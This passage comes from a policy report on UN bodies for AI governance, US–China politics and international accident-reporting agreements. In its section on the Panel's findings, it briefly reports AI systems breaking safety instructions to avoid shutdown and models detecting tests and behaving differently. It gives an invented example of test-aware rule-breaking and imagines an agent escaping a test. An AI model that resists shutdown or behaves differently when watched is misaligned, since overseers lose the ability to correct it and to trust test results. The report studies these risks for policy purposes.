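The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out what each body may do. Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve for three years and represent only themselves. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They review existing research and publish one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can therefore report that safety tests are unreliable, but it cannot recommend that governments require better ones.

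The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alongside existing UN conferences. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. The summary is their own account of the discussion, so it doesn't commit any government to anything.

The Assembly adopted these terms without a vote, although the American delegation could have demanded one. At the same meeting, the delegation demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

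The United States was less accommodating by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. It requested a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert's links with a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. More than 70 countries cast no vote, so the result is better evidence of US isolation than of strong support for the Panel among other countries.

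### The military exclusion

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI, and negotiators tightened this restriction over successive drafts of the terms. The second draft noted only that the Global Digital Compact concerned the non-military domain. The third excluded military uses from the resolution itself, and by July 2025 the fourth had extended the exclusion to all work of the Panel and the Dialogue. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* takes this as a sign that states prefer to discuss military AI in separate security forums.

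It would therefore be unfair to criticise the two bodies for doing nothing to prevent an accidental war. It is fairer to compare how they and accident agreements handle civilian failures, some of which the new American–Chinese incident channel may also cover. If an AI agent escapes from a company's test and shuts down a foreign hospital, the Panel can study the causes and the Dialogue can discuss how countries should report such events. If the agent enters a naval command network instead, neither body can address the military side of the case.

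The exclusion can also limit the Panel to studying only part of an incident. In the spring of 2026, an American analyst's chatbot wrongly identified nuclear parts on a Chinese ship. The Panel's first report discusses the underlying weakness, which is that language models can present false statements as facts, but the Panel could not examine how the armed forces came to act on the chatbot's answer.

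The two bodies require little of governments. Agreeing to receive a yearly report is easier than agreeing to tell a rival about one's own accidents, so the consensus of August 2025 is weak evidence that 193 countries could agree on a duty to report accidents.

### What the Panel found

The Panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. Its main safety finding is that AI's abilities are improving faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that this gap could lead to catastrophe. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Nobody can guarantee scientifically that AI agents will follow their instructions, and there is growing evidence that some already do not. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

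The Panel describes several obstacles to better testing. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. A model may also have memorised the answers to a public test during training, or it may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

This last problem means that a good test result may not be reassuring. In an invented example, an AI agent breaks a safety rule in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always obeys the rule in those. Testers would see a violation in only 1% of their tests and would think the agent ten times safer than it is.

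The Panel also warns that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Its own yearly reports may come too late for the same reason. It cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as long between reports. The Panel can publish shorter briefs in between, but the subjects it has named so far include the environment and child safety, not loss of control.

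*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence. But one co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them when he addressed the UN Security Council that September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also wanted rapid incident reporting, as well as secure channels for sharing newly discovered threats. People have thus proposed accident reporting among many countries as well as between two, though the Security Council meeting did not set up a system for it.

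### The first Dialogue and its broad agenda

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The participants adopted no rules. The co-chairs' summary records broad support for narrowing the gap between countries with and without AI, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating more.

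The most practical proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link the many existing efforts to govern AI without creating a world regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests starting with shared terms, comparable categories of risk and incident reports that different countries can read and combine. Costa Rica proposed having a minimum version in place by 2027. Shared terms could also help the American–Chinese incident channel. Chatham House accepts that the proposal can't bind either power, and expects it to be most useful among other countries.

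The Dialogue's agenda was broad partly because governments and other participants wanted different things from it. The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies, researchers and campaigners, put safety first.

Capacity-building means helping countries obtain the computers, data, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. It appeals to governments because most countries have little computing power for AI. The Panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest AI supercomputers. A government with no frontier laboratory can do little to make an American model safer, but it can train teachers to use one or collect data in a local language. Most UN members have no frontier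 laboratory, and each has the same vote as the United States.

Capacity and safety overlap, however. The Panel reports that AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. A government that can't test a model in its own people's language has both a capacity problem and a safety problem. Even so, the Dialogue has only two days to cover the seven topics the Assembly gave it, which include safety, human rights and open-source software.

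### American objections

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The next day the United States skipped the meeting that launched the Dialogue, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

CSIS traces this position to a July 2025 plan in which the Trump administration complained that international efforts often favoured "burdensome regulations" and were open to Chinese influence. The administration wanted other countries to buy American technology, so that American standards would spread without a treaty. It also doubted the danger of AI, and Kratsios called existential risk, the fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival, an "ideological fixation".

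When the Assembly appointed the Panel, the American delegate also complained that the Panel and the Dialogue went beyond the UN's proper work of peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to the Inquirer, the delegate said the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent way". Secretary-General António Guterres said they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. Two of the 40 members are American, the most the rules allow.

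By September 2026, much of the American argument rested on sovereignty. Trump told the General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that Americans' elected representatives would make America's rules and that other countries should do the same, according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He did not think AI's rapid progress justified pausing it or constraining it through new global structures.

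Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can tell a country what to do, so the United States seems to be objecting mainly to what might follow, as it seemed to in its 2025 vote on military AI. Kratsios said that international discussion must not "drift towards global governance", and there is some reason to expect that it will. The Assembly has asked the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to seek "common understandings" among governments on the priorities for international AI governance, and Guterres wants a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. But governments would have to agree to each further step, and the United States could refuse to join a treaty it disliked.

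The United States does accept some exchanges with other countries. Kratsios favoured sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), and two days after the speech the White House announced the incident channel with China. An American adviser had also spoken at the Geneva Dialogue, mainly about economic growth and AI adoption. In 2019, Trump's first administration had gone further by endorsing AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

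### What China wants from the UN

China takes almost the opposite position in public. At the Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global governance system based on consensus, with technical standards and emergency plans, according to the Russian technology site CNews. He also attacked unnamed major powers for seeking "digital hegemony", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

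CSIS argues that Beijing uses the UN to weaken American leadership and win goodwill among developing countries. If rules were made by consensus, the United States would be one voice among many. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu was clearly referring to American controls on chip exports when he condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers" at the Council in 2025.

Technical standards offer China another kind of influence. A Chinese state-backed academy leads an effort at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to develop shared tests for AI models. Stokel-Walker (2026), *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, raises the concern that whoever writes such tests helps decide which models count as safe. China's support for open-source AI at the UN also suits Chinese companies. But that support may conflict with China's calls for safety because, as the Panel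 notes, developers can do little to prevent misuse of downloadable models.

These interests don't prove that China is insincere. The United States has commercial reasons for its position too, and a country can benefit from a rule that is also good for others. China's support has required few concessions so far, because neither UN body can restrict a Chinese laboratory. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, China's delegate asked it to treat capacity-building, rather than safety, as a core issue. Whether Beijing accepted a UN safety rule that its own companies opposed would be a better test of its sincerity.

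### Divisions among the other countries

The United States is not completely isolated, because Russia holds a similar view on sovereignty. Russia told the Security Council in September 2026 that each country should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. But Russia also wanted governments to continue the discussion by consensus, and two months later it sponsored its own UN resolution.

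The Russian text described AI as a technology for everyone, called for wider access for developing countries and warned against letting a few companies and states monopolise it. Like the Panel's terms, it excluded military uses. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. CNews reported that the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved it in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

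Countries that opposed the text or abstained outnumbered its supporters by 99 to 79. A Russian diplomat blamed Western governments, saying they disliked the passages on sharing technology. That is one side's explanation, and some governments may have objected mainly to the sponsors. Many governments will support a UN role in AI and still reject a particular UN text.

China has also led the creation of an AI organisation outside the UN. In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva Dialogue opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in China. The United States did not sign, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). China presents the organisation as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. Its creation is in some tension with Beijing's view that the UN should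 be the main forum, though a country can support both.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the summer and aims to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI. The two powers can also sign the same document when it promotes the industry. On 2 September, their ministers and others from the G20 group of large economies agreed on a statement supporting innovation, investment and technical standards.

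Even the Panel's supporters disagree about who should control it. CSIS found that many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries stressed the right of states to shape the Panel. France has asked countries to write common rules within the UN, but President Emmanuel Macron also intends France to compete in developing frontier models.

### How well the two bodies have done

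According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website, the Dialogue is meant to make governance reflect the priorities of all nations. It has done well on attendance. The Panel cites a UN count of 118 countries that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance, while 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva. Giving them all influence is harder, since even five-minute speeches from every delegation would have taken more than 13 hours.

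The Panel has done better at its own task of providing shared evidence. Experts from the United States, China, Russia and many smaller countries broadly agreed on a report within five months of their appointment. A government that distrusts both American companies and Chinese officials now has another source to consult. However, the Panel can only review others' research and cannot demand test results from OpenAI or DeepSeek, so it depends on the same disclosures it criticises as inadequate.

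The two bodies pass the first of the four feasibility tests, since governments agreed to create them. China takes part willingly and the United States grudgingly, but the Panel doesn't need American approval to publish. Like the Geneva weapons talks, neither body has a role in an emergency.

A binding agreement on AI looks unlikely. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, said in July that it was essentially unachievable in the current political climate. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) found that states remain the main decision-makers in multilateral forums, even when companies and campaigners take part, and that these forums produce non-binding commitments. American opposition is not the only cause, but it makes change harder.

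The Panel and the Dialogue have kept working despite that opposition, which is modest evidence that they could survive a political break. Both are very new and rely partly on voluntary funding. The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027. The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during the session that begins that September.

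## Do nationalist governments prefer two-country deals?

At the UN in September 2026, the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI, and two days later it announced an incident channel with China. Research partly supports a nationalist explanation of both decisions, in which a government that distrusts international bodies may prefer to deal directly with a rival. But research also finds that nationalist and populist governments seldom leave international organisations, cooperate quietly with some they attack in public, and occasionally found new ones.

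Most of the research is about populists rather than nationalists. Populist leaders claim to speak for the true people against a corrupt elite. Copelovitch and Pevehouse (2019), in *International organizations*, treat populism and nationalism as separate forces and find that objections to international bodies vary widely between countries. Many leaders are both populist and nationalist, but findings about populists don't automatically apply to nationalists.

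### How often nationalists leave international bodies

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) used news archives to record exits across 198 countries and 534 organisations. They found 488 exits since 1914, including suspensions. Of these, 387 were withdrawals, or three to four a year worldwide. Neither nationalism nor populism was systematically linked to leaving. Countries left more often when their preferences had diverged from other members' or when their power was declining. They were no more likely to leave bodies with strong enforcement powers, which is surprising if governments leave mainly to escape authority.

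Some political scientists disagree and find that nationalism is an important cause of withdrawals. Even if it isn't, past withdrawals are weak evidence of whether a government would join something new. A government can also stay in an organisation and obstruct it, as the United States did when it blocked the appointment of appeal judges at the World Trade Organization.

Governments often threaten to leave international organizations as a way of bargaining, and by some calculations they carry out only about one in ten of these threats. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for the United States and stayed. American opposition to UN work on AI seems unlikely to be a similar tactic, because American delegates have rejected the idea itself instead of asking for better terms.

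### Public hostility and private cooperation

Populists may object less to international bodies than to being seen working with them. *Covert Participation* (Carnegie, Clark and Kaya, 2021) examined about 55,000 written statements that representatives of 99 countries filed before International Monetary Fund (IMF) board meetings between 1987 and 2017. The IMF keeps these statements secret for at least three years. According to *How Hostile Actors Cooperate with International Organizations*, a Journal of Politics blog post summarising the later published version, countries with populist leaders filed about 80% more statements than others. Their statements were just as positive in tone, but these countries were less likely to take part in the IMF's public lending programmes.

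This suggests that a nationalist government might accept technical work inside a UN body if the work attracted little attention. In November 2025 the United States joined the consensus for a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity. But the IMF offers loans and economic advice, while the UN's AI panel has little to offer a country whose own companies build the leading models. The agreements between Trump and Xi also don't fit the pattern of quiet cooperation, since the two presidents announced most of them around summits. Meeting a powerful rival as an equal probably looks better to nationalist voters than taking advice from international officials.

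*Global Governance under Populism* (Carnegie, Clark and Zucker, 2024) is less encouraging for accident agreements. It examines 252 health and environmental statistics in a World Bank database from 1990 to 2018, and finds that a country typically left three or four more of them blank when a populist took office. Among developed countries, the gap between reported greenhouse gas emissions and independent estimates also grew by about 25%. The result for missing data held after the researchers controlled for nationalism, though they could not rule out every other cause.

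Populists might withhold data because they distrust the organisations that receive it, or lack it because they have dismissed scientists and cut budgets. The errors in emissions reports did not consistently overstate or understate emissions, which fits lost expertise better than deliberate deception. A two-country AI channel would avoid the distrust but not the loss of expertise, because an American official can't warn Beijing about a fault that nobody left in the government understands.

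The IMF study finds more cooperation under populists, and the World Bank study finds less. The type of data may explain the difference, because the World Bank study found less cooperation on health and environmental data but no meaningful effect on other statistics, which were mostly economic. AI incident reports would depend on technical experts, as health and environmental data do. However, a government has a stronger reason to explain an apparent attack than to fill in a missing health statistic.

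### When leaders run foreign policy themselves

*Populism and International Relations* (Destradi and Plagemann, 2019) compares Narendra Modi in India, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines with their non-populist predecessors. All four populists sidelined professional diplomats and made more decisions themselves or with small groups of advisers. Destradi and Plagemann expect such leaders to trust their personal relations with other leaders more than formal channels. That would make them well suited to deals made at summits.

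The four differed much more in how they treated international bodies. Turkey gradually disengaged from them under Erdoğan. Duterte threatened to leave and "burn down" the UN, yet the Philippines ratified the Paris climate agreement under him. He also left alone the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which has a principle of not interfering in its members' affairs. Under Modi, India kept contributing about as many UN peacekeepers as before, at least until 2017. Chávez helped found new regional organisations as a counterweight to the United States. These leaders could accept or even promote a large organisation if it raised their country's status, weakened a rival or did not interfere with them.

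Nationalist leaders do not always protect agreements between two countries either. Modi's government suspended the Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan in 2025. In a later study based partly on 71 expert interviews in three countries, Destradi and Plagemann found that populists escalate disputes when they both use foreign policy heavily to mobilise voters and strongly personalise decisions. The same personal control that lets a leader agree to a hotline without consulting diplomats also lets them start a crisis.

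### Selling an agreement at home

A two-country accident agreement has several political advantages for a nationalist leader. It creates no international office with authority over the country. The leader can take personal credit for it, which is harder with a text that 193 governments negotiated, and can point to the rival's matching promise as proof that the country got something in return. These advantages are plausible, but voters may barely notice them. In December 2010, just before the US Senate voted on the New START nuclear treaty with Russia, a Pew survey found that a majority of Americans supported it, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. An agreement with China on AI might attract more attention, especially if the president announced it beside Xi.

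Political commitments also avoid the Senate, where a treaty needs two thirds of the votes cast. The 1963 hotline agreement, the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement and the 1972 naval agreement all took effect without a Senate vote. New START passed by 71 votes to 26, only six more than it needed.

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists 15 major arms control agreements that the United States made with the Soviet Union or Russia, some of which included other countries. Congress approved nine of the ten two-country agreements and four of the five with more members. The exceptions were SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter withdrew from consideration, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The sample is too small to prove much, but it gives no sign that senators preferred two-country treaties. A president can also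 avoid a Senate vote by making a political commitment with 20 countries, so the Senate's two-thirds rule better explains why governments choose non-binding texts than why they choose a single partner.

### Whether hawks find agreements easier

Trump's reputation for toughness towards China might help him reach an agreement with it. The usual comparison is with President Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist who visited China in 1972. Survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) found that hawks, leaders who favour confrontation, were better placed at home than doves to begin improving relations with an enemy.

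The usual explanation is that voters and most legislators know less about a rival than the president does. Suppose senators think there is a 50% chance that China would keep a limit on military AI. A hawkish president proposes the limit only if intelligence shows that China would keep it. A dovish president also proposes it in that case, but would propose it 80% of the time even if China would cheat. Senators can then be certain that China would comply if the hawk proposes the limit, but should raise their estimate to only about 56% if the dove does.

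Kreps, Saunders and Schultz built a mathematical model on this idea and compared two pairs of treaties. They conclude that doves can also win approval but have to make more concessions. A dove needs an endorsement from a well-informed legislator with a reputation for caution, who can demand something in return. President Barack Obama secured New START partly by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons. President George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed with no votes against it. In the list of 15 agreements, all nine that Republican presidents signed won approval, compared with four of the six that Democrats signed, although Kreps and colleagues do not consider the difference statistically significant.

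This advantage should matter much less for an accident channel than for a limit, because the United States may fall behind if China breaks a limit but loses almost nothing if China never uses the channel. Trump's reputation would therefore be most useful for an agreement on limits, which he has refused to negotiate.

Hawks may also lose their advantage abroad, because a rival may receive their friendly gestures less warmly than a dove's, as Mattes and Weeks (2022) argue in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, adds that hawks have the advantage only where leaders must answer to voters. The Soviet Union's Mikhail Gorbachev and Egypt's Anwar Sadat were doves who faced no serious electoral check, and could pursue peace without proving their toughness to the public. On this theory, Xi has little need to persuade Chinese voters, and whether he wants an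 agreement matters more.

All this research explains how leaders win support for cooperation with an enemy, but it doesn't show that they prefer one partner to many. A hawk may be comfortable in a large alliance, while a nationalist who wants to avoid foreign wars may distrust all alliances.

### What Washington left and what it joined

*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that in early 2025 Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to. On 7 January 2026 he announced withdrawals from 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. This is strong evidence that his administration distrusts many such bodies, but the number overstates how much cooperation the withdrawals ended.

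The United States belongs to about 90 formal organisations of governments, and only a handful were on the withdrawal list, among them bodies for tropical timber, for lead and zinc, and for the preservation of cultural property. Most of the other entries outside the UN were looser forums, coalitions and funds. The list also included the United Nations University, which has no member states, so the United States had no membership to end, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out in a brief published by the university. The United States kept its veto in the UN Security Council and the largest voting share in the World Bank. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that Washington was leaving smaller bodies where it had less influence and disagreed with the work.

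The administration has also set up large groups of its own. On 25 June 2026, at the second summit of its Pax Silica partnership, it presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, asking governments to treat AI mainly as an opportunity rather than something to restrict. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that more than 20 countries supported the initiative. At the summit, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau attacked "the myth of AI global governance" in the UN and in China's new AI organisation.

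Another official, Jacob Helberg, defined sovereignty to suit the partnership. He said a country was sovereign if it could contribute to future breakthroughs, alone or with trusted partners, even if it did not make every technology itself. American officials can thus describe a group of more than 20 countries as a way to strengthen sovereignty, while treating the UN's voluntary discussions as a threat to it.

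They have also accepted the G20 ministers' September 2026 statement on AI, even though the G20 includes China. According to the Washington Examiner, the statement supports innovation and investment and covers workforce training and intellectual property. The ministers adopted it by consensus, so the United States could have blocked anything it disliked. Neither text puts an international body in charge of American companies.

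These cases suggest that the administration cares more about who sets the agenda, and whether the result might restrict American companies, than about how many countries take part. It followed the same pattern with China, agreeing to an incident channel but refusing to discuss limits on AI.

China's behaviour also counts against a simple link between nationalism and two-country deals. China insists on sovereignty at least as strongly as the United States does, yet it supports UN forums on AI. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a comparison of the two countries' AI plans of July 2025, describes China's long effort to build coalitions of developing countries that will vote with it in UN bodies. China also offers these countries technology and training. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership*, by Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, notes a wider trend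 in which some democracies have wavered in their support for international organisations while authoritarian states have increased their commitments.

A government that expects to win UN votes has less reason to fear the UN's authority. When the General Assembly appointed its AI panel, only one other country voted with the United States. This matches the finding that countries tend to leave organisations once their preferences differ from other members'. American nationalism may have helped create that difference, but being outvoted would give even an internationalist government a reason to prefer smaller groups.

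### Would a less nationalist government act differently?

Biden's government supported many international institutions that Trump's attacks, so comparing the two gives some idea of what nationalism changes.

| | Biden | Trump's second term |
|---|---|---|
| AI talks with China alone | Held in 2024 | Resumed in 2026 |
| Non-binding UN resolution on military AI | Supported in 2024 | Opposed in 2025 |
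| Binding UN rules on autonomous weapons | Resisted in 2021 | Opposed in 2026 |

The two presidents differed only in their attitude to the non-binding resolution. Both talked to China directly, understandably, since no other country has comparable AI companies and armed forces. Both also resisted binding rules on weapons they might want to use. Great powers with very different politics often do this. Britain and France, for example, joined the United States and Russia in voting against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command.

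Biden also combined talks with China and work in larger groups. In 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a voluntary statement on AI safety from an international summit in Britain. The comparison suggests that nationalism ruled out part of the UN route without making the two-country route more attractive. The comparison is imperfect because AI became much more capable between the two presidencies and China's companies became stronger competitors.

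### Do leaders' deals outlast them?

An agreement that avoids the Senate is also easier for the next president to drop. The talks on AI that Biden's officials began in Geneva lapsed when Trump took office. Presidents have repeatedly reversed each other's decisions on membership of UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation. Ronald Reagan took the United States out, George W. Bush brought it back, Trump left again, Biden rejoined, and Trump's latest withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. About half of countries that leave an international organisation eventually return, so an American absence from UN bodies may not last either.

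Senate approval makes an agreement harder to abandon, but doesn't make it permanent. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, each after about three decades. The 1972 naval agreement, which never went to the Senate, survived several changes of leadership in both countries. Peace between Egypt and Israel depended heavily on Sadat and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin, but it survived Sadat's assassination in 1981 and Begin's resignation two years later. By then Israel had returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt, and both countries would have lost a great deal by going back to war.

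The AI incident channel does not yet give either country benefits on that scale, so its survival will probably depend more on the people who run it. Leaders who make foreign policy personally tend to weaken the permanent staff who could keep an agreement going after those leaders leave. If officials in both countries are using the channel regularly when Trump's term ends in January 2029, a new president would have to decide to close it. It could lapse if it still depends on Bessent and He Lifeng and nobody takes over from them.

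## Is it the small number of countries or the modest subject that makes agreement easier?

The AI incident channel between the United States and China has only two members and requires little of them. Either feature might explain why the two governments accepted it so quickly. Sorting other agreements by how many members they have and how much they require helps to separate the two explanations.

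| | Few countries | Many countries |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and miscalculation | American–Soviet, US–China and India–Pakistan channels and rules | Nuclear accident convention (1986), Pacific naval code (2014), UN cyber contact directory (2024), European rules on military notice (1975 onwards) |
| Limits | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987), New START (2010), Obama–Xi cyber understanding (2015) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), autonomous weapons talks (since 2014) |

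Accident agreements between two countries have a mixed record:

- American–Soviet hotline (1963): both governments used it during the 1967 war.
- American–Soviet nuclear accidents agreement (1971): there is little evidence that anyone relied on it in an emergency.
- American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972): the navies kept meeting through the worst years of the 1980s.
- US–China defence telephone link (2008): China declined a call about the balloon in 2023.
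- India–Pakistan military hotline: India reportedly did not use it to explain its stray missile in 2022, but the armies used it to settle a truce in 2025.
- US–China AI incident channel (2026): both governments have confirmed it, but there is no public sign that it has opened.

The third test of feasibility, use in a real incident, does not suit limits because nobody invokes a missile ceiling in an emergency. A fairer test for limits is whether governments kept them.

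### The nuclear accident convention of 1986

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose it while fallout spread across Europe. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called for a convention on reporting such accidents. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and adopted a draft by consensus less than four weeks later, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted the convention on 26 September, and the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed it immediately. It took effect a month later.

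The drafters had a text to start from. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that the convention was based on guidelines for reporting nuclear accidents that the Soviet Union had helped write and the agency had published in 1984. Most governments also wanted to keep nuclear power and needed to restore public confidence in it, so both the Soviet Union and its critics stood to gain from a quick agreement.

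The negotiators also postponed the hardest questions. The Netherlands wanted governments to report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, even if no contamination was likely to cross a border. The conference referred this and similar proposals to the agency's board for later discussion. Hans Blix, who headed the agency, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

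The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a government to tell the agency and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then send whatever it knows about the cause, the radioactive release and the weather, and respond to requests for more information as far as it reasonably can. These duties to notify and share information apply only if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's radiological safety. For other accidents, notification is voluntary. Every member must keep a contact point available at all times.

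The convention does not cover nuclear weapons. The five countries that openly had them in 1986 promised separately to disclose any weapons accident likely to affect a neighbour. The great powers also opposed a duty to report radioactivity from weapons tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl's Legacy*. The 1971 American–Soviet agreement had therefore covered more military secrets than this larger one.

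The convention easily passes the first two tests. It has 136 parties, four of which are international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The Soviet Union ratified it in December 1986, and Russia took over its membership, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1997).

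The convention has worked less consistently in practice. When an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, the IAEA reached Japan's official contact point 95 minutes after the earthquake and sent its first message to other members 45 minutes later. But Japan supplied its information under the convention's voluntary article (IAEA, 2011), so the contact points' usefulness that day did not depend on the duty to report.

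In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance not normally found in air. No country told the agency that it was the source, although the convention requires this, according to *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* by ASN, the French nuclear regulator. French simulations pointed to a release between the Volga and the Urals, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Russia's weather service had measured 986 times the usual level near the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied any incident at its nuclear facilities, according to *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). An international commission investigated but reached no joint conclusion, which ENSREG, the European regulators' group, said it regretted.

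If the source was Russian, the government had little to gain by admitting it. Nobody was likely to mistake a faint radioactive cloud for an attack, so silence carried almost no risk of war. The amounts reaching other countries were also small enough that it was debatable whether the duty applied. A government would face a similar choice if an AI system from one of its companies caused harm abroad without appearing hostile.

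### Naval signals and cyber contacts

Some large accident agreements took longer to reach than the one after Chernobyl. In 2000, Pacific navies began discussing a code for chance encounters at sea. At their 2012 meeting, China was the only country to reject it. A Chinese admiral later explained that the word "code" had suggested a legally binding agreement, according to Le Mière (2014). In April 2014, the 21 members of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium approved the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea at a meeting in Qingdao, China. The title kept the word "code", but navies adopt it "on a voluntary and non-binding basis", according to the text quoted in Beijing Review (2014).

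The code tells crews which coloured flares to fire in different situations and gives them a list of English phrases, according to gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*. The navies of the United States, China, Russia, Japan, Vietnam and the Philippines were among those that approved it. Stars and Stripes' *Agreement signed on guidelines for unplanned maritime encounters* (2014) links it to a near-collision between a Chinese ship and an American cruiser the year before.

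All the main navies took part, but the code covers only naval ships and aircraft. *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* points out that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law enforcement. The smaller US–Chinese agreement of 2014 also left out China's coast guard, so the number of countries doesn't explain the gap. Nor does it explain China's objection in 2012, which concerned legal force and could have been raised in talks between two countries.

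The UN directory of cyber contacts took almost as long. UN experts first mentioned national contact points for cyber crises in 2013 and proposed a directory in 2015, but members did not agree to create it until 2022. It opened in May 2024 with contacts from 92 countries (Dominioni, 2026, *Confidence-building measures*), just under half of the UN's members. A government that suspects an intrusion came from another country can use the directory to look up whom to ask.

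Some governments worried that the directory would infringe on their sovereignty, and some opposed using it to pass political judgement on other countries' conduct. Proposals for tests and exercises won little support until their supporters presented them as ways to keep the directory working. UN officials now email the contacts and ask them to confirm receipt within 24 hours, and the first simulation exercise took place in March 2025.

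A day is a long time in a cyber crisis, and there seems to be no public report of the directory helping in one. But NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia still wanted to improve the directory in July 2026, although it also wanted binding agreements on information security. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* records the UN's disarmament chief saying that month that countries had regularly found consensus on cyber security even when the wider international climate was poor.

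### Notice of military exercises in Europe

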